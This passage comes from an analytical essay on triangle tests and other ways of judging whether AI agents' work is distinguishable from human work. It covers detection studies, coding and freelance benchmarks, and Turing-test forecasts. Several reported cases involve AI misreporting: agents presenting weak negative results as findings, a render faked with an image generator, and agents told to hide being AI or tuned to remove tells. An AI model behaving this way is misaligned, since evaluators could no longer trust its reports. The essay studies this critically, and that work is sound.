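Farrell concludes that chance would produce far fewer than the 20 translators, out of 68, who separated Moravia's story from the other two, but this depends on how people guess. He assumes that a guesser first decides how many of the stories are human, with zero, one, two and three equally likely, and then picks which ones. That gives one chance in twelve of getting every story right and the same chance of getting every story wrong. Either result separates Moravia's story, so about 11 translators would do it by luck. If each translator instead flips a mental coin for each story, both chances rise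 to one in eight and the expected number rises to 17, which is not far below 20.

Translators who gave scores near the middle would lower the number expected from coin flips. There can't have been many, because the scores for each story had a standard deviation of around 4 points, which is large on a scale from 0 to 10. So the experiment doesn't show whether the translators perceived any difference. If each translator had been asked to pick the odd story out of three, the chance rate would have been one third however they guessed.

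All 68 translators read the same three stories, so the results can't support a general conclusion. Farrell also chose the two ChatGPT stories that students in his earlier study had most often mistaken for human writing, so this test used ChatGPT's most convincing work.

### News items and unannounced teammates

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people can't tell AI news items from human ones. In their study, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of single news items, using sliders to rate how human and how genuine each item seemed. The AI items came from six models, the newest being GPT-4o. Average ratings for human and AI items didn't differ significantly ($p$ = 0.38).

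However, about 98 percent of the items were machine-written. If the judgments split the same way, only about 46 were about human writing. The paper reports a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the two averages, which is what the test result would give if the two groups were equal in size. With only 46 judgments in one group, the same result corresponds to a difference of about 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.3. So the experiment can't rule out a modest difference, and it's much weaker evidence than 2,318 judgments would suggest.

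The imbalance also makes it hard to tell skill from suspicion. Loth and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But when nearly every item is machine-written, someone who suspects everything of being AI work will also score well. Including equal numbers of human and AI items would have separated skill from suspicion.

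In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, the 786 participants didn't know beforehand that AI might be involved. After a ten-minute group discussion, they had to label each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labeled 31.7 percent of the AI teammates and 27.6 percent of the human teammates as AI. The d-prime was 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just includes zero.

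This is a single-item test with unsuspecting evaluators, whereas evaluators in a triangle test know from the start that there is a difference to find. The researchers had also instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being AI. The result is useful for estimating how often an undisclosed agent would go unnoticed in an online discussion, but it is a poor guide to how well people could detect one if they were looking.

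### Noticing a difference and naming the source

In 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that put human and AI passages side by side and asked readers which one "reads better". The journalist Max Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* and says people greatly over-interpreted its results. He objects to what people take a preference in such a quiz to mean, but doesn't dispute that most people have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing, or that they often like it better.

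Read thinks that readers first decide which passage sounds human and then prefer it for that reason. People tend to favour passages labelled as human, even when an AI wrote them. If readers in the quiz wrongly thought the smoother passage was the human one, this bias would have led them to choose the AI's passage. A question about quality would then mostly measure their beliefs about what AI writing looks like.

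This is plausible, but the quiz can't test it. Read also mentions a simpler explanation. Companies train chatbots partly by showing people two answers and rewarding the model for the kind they choose, so AI writing should do well in this sort of comparison. An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by showing the same passages to people who don't know AI is involved. If they still prefer the AI passages, the first explanation is at best incomplete.

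Read more usefully distinguishes noticing a difference from naming its source. He cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people judging whether poems were human or AI-written were right only 46.6 percent of the time. The researchers' explanation was that readers took the simplicity of the AI poems as a human quality and the difficulty of the human poems as machine incoherence. People also struggled to tell AI pictures from human ones in the blogger Scott Alexander's test that year. The models in both tests are long out of date, but the GPT-4.5 result shows the same kind of error on a larger scale.

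Such errors don't matter in a triangle test, so the test may reveal differences that "which is AI?" tests understate. This helps only when people perceive a fairly large difference, as they did with GPT-4.5.

### What makes AI work easier to spot

Instructions and post-processing had the largest effects in these studies. The persona prompt raised the share of interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human from 36 to 73 percent. Bergen thinks models can appear human but aren't as good at working out for themselves how to do it. In the slide experiment, SlideForge and Claude Code both relied mainly on Opus 4.7, yet participants called 10.7 percent of SlideForge's slides AI-made and 77.4 percent of Claude Code's. SlideForge adds a trained detector of slide components and repeated checks against the original slide. The same model may therefore have very different detection rates with different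 prompts and tools.

The evidence on whether experience helps evaluators is mixed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported by far the best human performance, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. Their annotators labelled 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to avoid detection. As in the news study, the annotators judged one item at a time, but they had whole articles and had to explain each decision.

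Other measures of experience made little difference. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowing about language models or using chatbots. Scores on an AI literacy test didn't predict who could identify AI teammates, and the translators' years of experience didn't help them. One possible reason is that people learn to recognise a particular model's style by editing its prose every day, rather than by knowing about AI or being good with language. Another may be that the personas in the chat studies suppressed much of the style that frequent users have learned to recognise.

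Russell and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and o1, and frequent users may do worse on text from newer models. Still, one mistake in 300 articles makes it unlikely that ordinary readers' near-chance scores are the limit of what people can perceive.

Longer samples should help, but none of these studies isolates the effect very well. The revisions in the meeting study were meant to remove features such as overly clean narratives and too few dropped topics. An average OSynth meeting has about 2,900 words, and annotators saw at most a tenth of one, which is hardly enough to reveal either feature. Farrell used complete stories because his earlier work suggested that plot contradictions and uniform sentence length are easier to notice in a longer passage. Sixteen percent of his translators identified all the stories correctly, compared with 9 percent of the students who read shorter extracts,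 but he also changed the number of stories and dropped the training.

Reading more also tires people. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news items and fell after about 30. Few participants read that many (the median was 12), and the shortage of human items makes accuracy hard to interpret here too. But a dozen triads of patches take much more reading than 30 short news items, so the order of the triads should vary between evaluators.

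Asking questions helps less than one might expect. Most interrogators in the Turing test made small talk, which let the model play its character. Those who said strange things or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions were the most accurate. UC San Diego students also did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. Questions seem to help when the evaluator has knowledge that the model lacks, or knows how models fail. A maintainer who runs an agent's patch on an unusual input does something similar with finished work.

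### AI evaluators and automatic detectors

Software often detects differences that people miss. A statistical model of the teammates' word use and timing identified the AI in 95.3 percent of the groups with two people and one AI, against a chance rate of one third. It did just as well without the timing data. The AI teammates used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and a more varied vocabulary. Participants looked instead for fast replies and a scripted tone, which were much less informative. This was a three-alternative test with a named target, since the model had been trained on labelled examples to recognize AI messages.

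An automatic detector also did better than the translators. It rated Moravia's story as 17 percent likely to be AI-written and the two ChatGPT stories as 83 and 94 percent likely. The translators' average ratings were 4.8 out of 10 for Moravia's story and 4.2 and 5.6 for the ChatGPT stories, so they rated one of the ChatGPT stories as more human than his.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between people, a language model and a detector, using cloned voices. Three annotators heard pairs of clips, each with a real meeting recording and a clone speaking the same words, and tried to pick the real one. They were right about 64 and 73 percent of the time against the two versions of Qwen3-TTS, the most convincing system. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the same pairs and was right 88 or 89 percent of the time.

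Gemini's advantage may be smaller than it looks. In the reported figures, the real recording was always clip A and Gemini had to name the synthetic clip, so always answering B would have scored 100 percent. Baroudi and colleagues also gave Gemini every pair in the reverse order, but used those results only to check for consistency. Averaging the two orders would have given a fairer score. Gemini also had no clear advantage on the weaker systems, where people were right at least 91 percent of the time.

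The specialised detector did much worse on the best clones. It flagged as fake only 1 percent of the clones from one version of Qwen3-TTS, but 17 percent of the corresponding real recordings. It flagged 89 percent of the clones from another system, XTTS-v2, but people also recognised those easily. On air-traffic radio, it flagged 99 percent of the genuine recordings as fake, apparently because the noisy channel was so different from the studio speech in its training data. A detector that works well on one kind of material can be useless on another, so researchers need to test it on the same kind of human work they plan to use.

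Language models can also miss signs of AI work. In early trials, Porada and colleagues used a writer and a judge from the same model family, and the judge accepted transcripts after one revision even though obvious tells remained. They therefore paired Claude with Gemini. Any AI evaluators in a triangle test should likewise come from a different model family than the agent.

AI evaluators would make a useful second panel. They can judge each triad in every order without tiring and at little cost, which makes position bias easy to measure and cancel out. The experimenter should report their scores separately from human scores.

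### Results by format

The chance rates and the evaluators' tasks differ, so the scores in this table don't form a ranking.

| Format | Study and material | Evaluators | Chance rate or baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired, live chat | Jones and Bergen, conversation | Students and people recruited online | 50% | 27% right with GPT-4.5 and a persona, 64% without |
| Paired, finished work | Porada and colleagues, meeting excerpts | 24 annotators | 50% | 56.3% right, 79.6% for the unrevised baseline |
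| Paired, finished work | Baroudi and colleagues, cloned voices | 3 annotators | 50% | 64% and 73% right for the best system |
| Single item | Zheng and colleagues, rebuilt slides | 8 participants | 23.6% of human slides called AI | 10.7% of SlideForge's called AI, 77.4% of Claude Code's |
| Single item | Loth and colleagues, news | 1,054 participants | Equal average ratings | No significant difference, but very few human items |
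| Single item after a chat | *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* | 786 unsuspecting teammates | 27.6% of people called AI | 31.7% of AI teammates called AI |
| Single item | Russell and colleagues, articles | Five frequent users, majority vote | 50% | 299 of 300 right |
| Three stories, each rated separately | Farrell, short stories | 68 translators | Depends on how people guess | 11 all correct, 9 exactly reversed |

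## Does being indistinguishable from human work mean being as capable?

No, an agent's work can pass as human and still be worse if evaluators miss its flaws. It can also be immediately recognizable as an agent's and be as good as an engineer's work, or better. A triangle test shows only whether evaluators see a difference, so measuring capability also requires finding out whether the difference matters.

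### Passing while worse

Suppose the agent's version of the function that lists the ten slowest requests in a server log stores each request under its duration, so that when two requests take the same time, the later one overwrites the earlier. The maintainer runs all three solutions on a short sample log in which no two durations match, and gets the same answer each time. The agent's code is also as tidy as the engineers', so she has to guess which solution is the agent's. On a busy server, where many requests take the same number of milliseconds, the agent's function would silently drop some of them.

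The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project in which the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders for a bathroom redesign. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking render, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed these defects.

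Work can also pass because evaluators see only the successes. Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers by itself, submitted three manuscripts to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such decisions involve a lot of luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

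For software, one could check what happens to agents' code after a project accepts it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that nearly a third of agents' merged pull requests later need bug fixes or refactoring (restructuring the code without changing what it does). Without the same figure for engineers, this doesn't show that the agents' code is worse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents with people and finds that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differ more from each other than from humans. The subtitle of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), "How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict", is a good reason not to rely on any single figure here.

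### Standing out while as good or better

In its August 2025 study, METR printed an agent's solution next to the human one for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji or an accented letter. The agent's function checks the type of every argument, has a comment above most steps and moves part of the work into a helper function. The human version has no comments and no type checks. Next to two solutions in the human style, the agent's would be easy to spot, but a maintainer couldn't tell from these features whether it cuts the text in the right place. The agent's code also has a clumsy but harmless branch for a count of zero, although the line that calculates the count always makes it at least one.

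An agent's work can also be distinguishable because it is better. Suppose the agent's log function handles compressed files and half-written lines and comes with 60 tests, while each engineer had time to write only eight by the same deadline. Evaluators would notice how much more the agent got done, even though they can't see how fast it worked. A maintainer would identify its solution as the odd one out within a minute, and might well prefer to merge it.

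The triangle score doesn't distinguish between better and worse. Suppose quality is the only thing evaluators notice, and measure the gap between the agent's average and the engineers' average in units of perceptual noise, as d-prime does. The standard model then gives these results:

| Agent's average quality | Correct in a triangle test | Agent's work preferred in a paired comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
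| 2 units below the engineers' | 60% | 8% |
| 1 unit below | 42% | 24% |
| Equal | 33% | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 42% | 76% |
| 2 units above | 60% | 92% |

If an agent improved steadily from the first row to the last, its work would seem to become more like human work and then less like it. A triangle score of 42 percent doesn't by itself show whether the agent is one unit below the engineers or one unit above them.

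### What speaks for the measure

The triangle test's main advantage is that it needs no answer key. Automated tests can check a bug fix, but nobody can write a complete list of correct answers for a design document or a research report.

Even for code, writing down what counts as good takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which open-source maintainers write the criteria for accepting a patch. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 40 hours of work per task, or about 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that covers correctness, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. A triangle test requires paying for human solutions, but nobody has to list in advance what might be wrong with the agent's solution.

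Lists also miss things. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried detailed rubrics for each project in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in fields like design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead. The AI researcher Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that developers also end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of test questions.

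However, any expert can do all of this by comparing an agent's work with human work without a checklist. The triangle test has the particular advantage of not depending on how strict the evaluator is. METR's maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable but accepted far fewer, so a slightly more lenient maintainer would probably have accepted more of them. A strict maintainer and a lenient one can still agree on which of three patches is the odd one out.

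If agents' and engineers' patches are completely indistinguishable to a maintainer, she will also accept both equally often, whatever her standards are, because she can only reject a patch for something she notices. But a null result doesn't establish that the patches give her exactly the same range of impressions. After a null result from 120 judgments, she might still prefer the engineer's patch in as many as 74 percent of pairs, if the undetected difference is one of quality. The argument also doesn't cover faults she misses in the time she has, such as the log function that drops requests.

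### What speaks against it

An AI can do better on a test of indistinguishability by imitating people, including their weaknesses. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest based on Turing's game, programs needed to simulate typing errors to fool the judges. In Jones and Bergen's study, ELIZA passed as human slightly more often than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can do far more. In a triangle test, developers who know that the result matters have a reason to train an agent to write eight tests, as a person might, instead of 60.

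Removing tells can therefore improve the result without improving the work. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's patches contain a serious bug, compared with 1 percent of engineers' patches, and maintainers always notice such a bug. The agent also writes far too many comments, so maintainers pick out its work in 60 percent of two-human triads. Its developer then tells it to comment less, and the bugs are the only remaining difference. A maintainer is now right when only the agent's patch has a bug, which happens in about 4.9 percent of triads. When no patch has one, which happens in 93.1 percent, she guesses. In nearly all the other triads an engineer's patch has a bug, which leads her to the wrong answer. Her expected score is

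$$P_c \approx 0.049 + \frac{0.931}{3} \approx 0.36$$

One instruction about comments lowered the judges' score from 60 percent to almost the chance rate, but the agent still produces five times as many serious bugs as the engineers do.

The same example shows that the triangle test measures reliability poorly, because rare failures hardly affect the score, however much damage they do. Maintainers would have to read about 2,000 triads, or 6,000 patches, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 36 and 33 percent. If they counted serious bugs instead, about 220 patches from each source would be enough.

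Evaluators who read only the finished reports also can't see how many steps a model took or how much it cost to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran several models on the same professional tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. (In each turn, the model decides on a step and carries it out.) Triangle scores can also make agents look less useful than they are, because an agent that matches an engineer's work for a tenth of the price gets the same score as one that costs as much as the engineer.

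The result also depends heavily on the evaluator. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as human evaluators did. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 percent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The Center says the judge passes more work because today's agents are bad at operating professional software, so it doesn't open a 3D file and inspect the geometry. An evaluator, human or AI, who lacks the skills the work requires will probably let poor work through.

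### Is human work the right yardstick?

"The next Turing tests", published in *Science* in August 2026 by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues, objects to using human imitation as a yardstick at all. One of the seven belongs to CHIA, a Cambridge research centre whose summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), says that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. But the article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

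The article proposes three perspectives to replace the question of whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than where it ranks on a single scale toward the human level. Partnership concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable in the long run or makes them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns the effects on society beyond the immediate user. *From Imitation to Insight*, King's E-Lab's write-up of a conference on the same theme, is milder, concluding that Turing's test isn't dead but has become a limiting metaphor.

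*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) responds to earlier criticism of this kind, arguing that critics mistake the practical contests that became common in the 1990s for Turing's idea. Pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky treated his proposal as a definition of the goal and never considered running the test. The paper may well be right about Turing, but its argument doesn't defend the triangle test, which is meant to be run.

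A more useful reply comes from *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which compares a simple version of the test with an enhanced one in which participants use two chats at once. It concludes that AI easily deceives people in simple settings, but that more structured tests reveal more. On this view, if judges are easily fooled, the test should be improved with more time, better evaluators and larger samples.

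A defender of the triangle test can add that human work is the natural standard for judging whether an agent could take over work that people do now. Experimenters can partly account for diversity by testing each kind of task separately. Partnership is harder to test, because triads of assisted and unaided work show how AI changes what engineers produce, but not whether they will still be able to program without it in five years. Comparing finished samples also can't measure the effects on society. So the article is persuasive as a criticism of treating human imitation as the goal of AI, but much less persuasive against a narrow test of whether one kind of work can stand in for another.

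In Ng's proposed test, a judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with regular feedback. A computer passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person, whether or not anyone can tell that it's a computer.

### What happens when experts judge the quality

In some studies, experts judge quality directly, and their results are a useful check on what indistinguishability would mean. In METR's August 2025 study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the human developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of them and judged that none was ready to merge.

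Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The sample is small, and the projects had unusually high standards. Still, a missing test file is easy to see, so evaluators in a triangle test would probably have identified many of these solutions as AI work.

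The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is the blinded study described earlier. It covered five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to solve the problem.

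METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer's approval. METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones because the tasks don't vary much in length, but it trusts the finding that the tests overstate the figure by a lot.

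Feedback or better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better. The main limit on comparing the study with a triangle test is that METR didn't ask the maintainers which patches they thought were AI work, though it notes that typical mistakes and styles could have given the source away. So the study shows how many patches maintainers would accept, but not whether the rejected ones looked more like AI work than the accepted ones.

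The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI work would be acceptable to clients in a wider range of fields. Its 240 freelance projects, which include jewellery design, animation, architecture and data analysis, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They know which version is human because it serves as the reference. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

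When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.) The older agents' failures were usually obvious enough that nobody would have needed a triangle test to tell the work from a professional's. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6 percent of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7 percent, and some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

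Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time. Almost all the work failed, however, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3 percent of the deliverables would agree about 94 percent of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes per judgment, which is plenty for an eight-second video but could be too short for work that is nearly good enough.

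The index also measures the dollar value of completed projects, which a triangle test can't do. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those made up only 1.2 percent of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and most other models up to $50, while the median price of the human work was $200.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and say which is better. According to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47 percent of the comparisons when the benchmark launched in September 2025, and GPT-5 38.8 percent. Those scores are a year old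 and don't measure how current models compare with people.

An AI can score near 50 percent on such a benchmark even when experts can tell its work from the professionals'. If its spreadsheets are always obviously better than theirs and its slides always obviously worse, it will win half the comparisons on an even mix of the two, but evaluators in a triangle test would pick out its work nearly every time.

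Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they caution that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The same would be true of a triangle test that used these tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a much less self-contained task. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

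The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small data sets that were hand-picked or artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

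The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an agent had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question because they had spent months on it. These biases could easily lower a paper's score by a point, but they are unlikely to explain scores this low, particularly since the AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues say that the research directions the agents proposed closely resembled their own. If evaluators had seen only a one-page plan from each source, they might well have failed to pick out the agent's. The agents' weaknesses appeared later, in how they carried out the plan and what they did when it wasn't working. A null result in a triangle test of research plans would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the agents can do research.

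### Asking both questions

Neither measure can replace the other, so an experimenter should ask both "which is odd?" and "which would you accept?" The table gives an example from the log-file task for each combination.

| | Maintainers would accept it | Maintainers would not accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Evaluators pick it out** | The agent's work has tells or is unusually good, like the solution with 60 tests. | The agent's work has visible defects, like a function that crashes on an empty log. |
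| **Evaluators do not pick it out** | The agent's work can replace an engineer's, as far as maintainers can see. It may still hide a bug, like the function that drops requests. | The agent's work is no better than the engineers' own poor work. All three functions ignore the project's conventions, for example. |

The bottom right cell is easy to overlook. With reviewers as strict as METR's, an agent could match human work perfectly and still have a third of its patches rejected. If the engineers in the test are beginners, being indistinguishable from them isn't much of an achievement. The experimenter should therefore report how often maintainers accept both the engineers' and the agent's solutions.

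The cells describe an agent's work in general. Placing a single patch in one of them is risky, because some maintainers will have picked it by luck.

Since one answer can influence the other, it's best to give the questions to different people, as the 40-issue protocol does.

If there aren't enough maintainers for that, the same people can answer both questions, as long as they answer them about different issues and finish all the acceptance decisions first. Half the maintainers review solutions to issues 1–20, one at a time and without being told the source, as in METR's study. The other half do the same for issues 21–40. The organisers then explain the triangle test and give each maintainer triads from the 20 issues she hasn't seen. This halves the number of triads per maintainer, so the test needs more maintainers for the same power.

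Maintainers should make their acceptance decisions before the triangle test, because looking for AI work may change how they review. A maintainer who has just spent two days looking for an agent's habits would probably start rejecting patches that have them. Reviewing first could affect the triangle test slightly by giving her practice with the project's patches, but it doesn't teach her which ones came from an agent. METR's maintainers reviewed several solutions to the same issue over time, and METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

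The experimenter can check what evaluators are noticing by comparing how many maintainers picked out each of the agent's solutions with how many other maintainers would accept it. If maintainers pick out 55 percent of the solutions that others reject but only 35 percent of those that others accept, they are mostly noticing defects, and the agent's acceptable work is hard to tell from the engineers'. If they pick out 55 percent of both, they are probably noticing tells, and the score is weak evidence about quality.

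Neither question will reveal the function that drops requests with equal durations, because maintainers who miss the bug will also accept the patch. To catch such bugs, the research group needs either hidden tests with awkward inputs, such as a log full of identical durations, or a record of how often merged code from each source needs fixing in the following months.

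## How could a triangle test settle a forecast about AI?

A milestone question needs an event that people on both sides would agree had happened, someone who will run the test, and a result that tells forecasters about what they care about. "By 2029, maintainers won't be able to tell an agent's patches from engineers' patches" falls short on all three. It doesn't specify which maintainers will judge, how large the patches will be or who will pay for the evaluation. Someone who makes this forecast may also be thinking mainly about programmers' jobs, and a comparison of patches is only indirect evidence about those.

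No existing forecasting question seems to use a triangle test, but several depend on whether judges can tell an AI from people. Their resolution criteria have problems that a triangle test could partly avoid.

### Bets on the Turing test

The most carefully specified forecasting question comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the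 three people.

The bet also sets up a committee to run the test, made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on, or their stand-ins. The committee picks the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Whoever calls for an early session must pay for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, expects a final session in 2029.

Even so, the published rules leave a large gap. They don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so they rank the four at random and call only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer would then pass a single trial 56 percent of the time. It would pass at least one of three trials 92 percent of the time but all three only 18 percent of the time, so the committee's choice of how many passes to require could determine who wins.

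Barnett (2020) posted a question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, forecasters there gave the computer an 85 percent chance of passing. A month later, a related market on the same test, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, stood at 52 percent on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The two groups may disagree about AI, but some of the gap could come from doubts about the event itself. Under a clarification to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only the Long Now Foundation's own test counts. One Manifold trader also argues that no company will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires.

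### Questions with nobody to run the test

The Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) resolves when someone publishes a credible account of a suitable test. Metaculus's administrators, rather than a committee, decide whether the test was good enough. "Adversarial" means that the judges try their best to identify the AI, and the human participants, called confederates, try their best to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20 percent of the confederates.

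This is more lenient than it sounds. With five confederates, the AI passes if half the judges rank it as more human than at least one of them, even if the other half all rank it last. If the judges were guessing, only one in six would rank it last. Under the standard noise model, judges who single out the AI half the time have a d-prime of about 1.15. The same d-prime would give 44 percent correct answers in a triangle test, or a $P_d$ of about 16 percent.

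Metaculus also has a question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must meet four criteria, including a maths exam, an old Atari game and a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it's the only one with an opponent. It may also be the hardest to settle. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", apparently because nobody was holding the contest any more.

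Metaculus's question about the first fully "general" AI system has a way around this. According to Manifold's copy of the rules, the question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The vote is a sensible fallback, but the developers' statement is less sensible because they may profit from making it.

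Manifold's *AGI When?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work) resolves to the year an AI becomes "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The AI doesn't have to take the test, but if it doesn't, someone has to guess how it would have done. The draft criteria refer to both Metaculus and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which use different tests.

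The headline year is also easy to misread because it is an average weighted by probability, and traders treat the last option, 2049, as "2049 or later". If they gave a 60 percent chance to 2030 and 40 percent to 2049, Manifold would display 2038, even though the median would be 2030. The displayed year was 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May, and a modest shift of money into the last option could explain the change.

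The human-machine parity question tests the quality of a machine's answers, not whether they can be told apart from a human's. Anthony (2016) posed it on Metaculus in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, and Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* gives the procedure. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same exam questions of a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions "designed to advantage" the students, and a disinterested third party scores the answers blindly. Nobody has to identify the machine, so an AI that is much better than the students passes easily even if its answers are recognizable.

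| Question | Forecast | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 | 85% on Metaculus | October 2025 |
| Same test by the end of 2029 | 52% on Manifold | November 2025 |
| First pass of a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Median May 2029 | October 2025 |
| First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027, middle half of the forecast September 2026 to November 2029 | October 2026, Metaculus |
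| First "general" AI | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | October 2026, Metaculus |
| AI capable of passing a high-quality Turing test | Average 2046 | May 2026, Manifold |
| Human-machine parity before 2040 | 96% on Metaculus | November 2025 |
| Human-machine parity before 2030 | 74% on Manifold | Undated |

### What finished work would change

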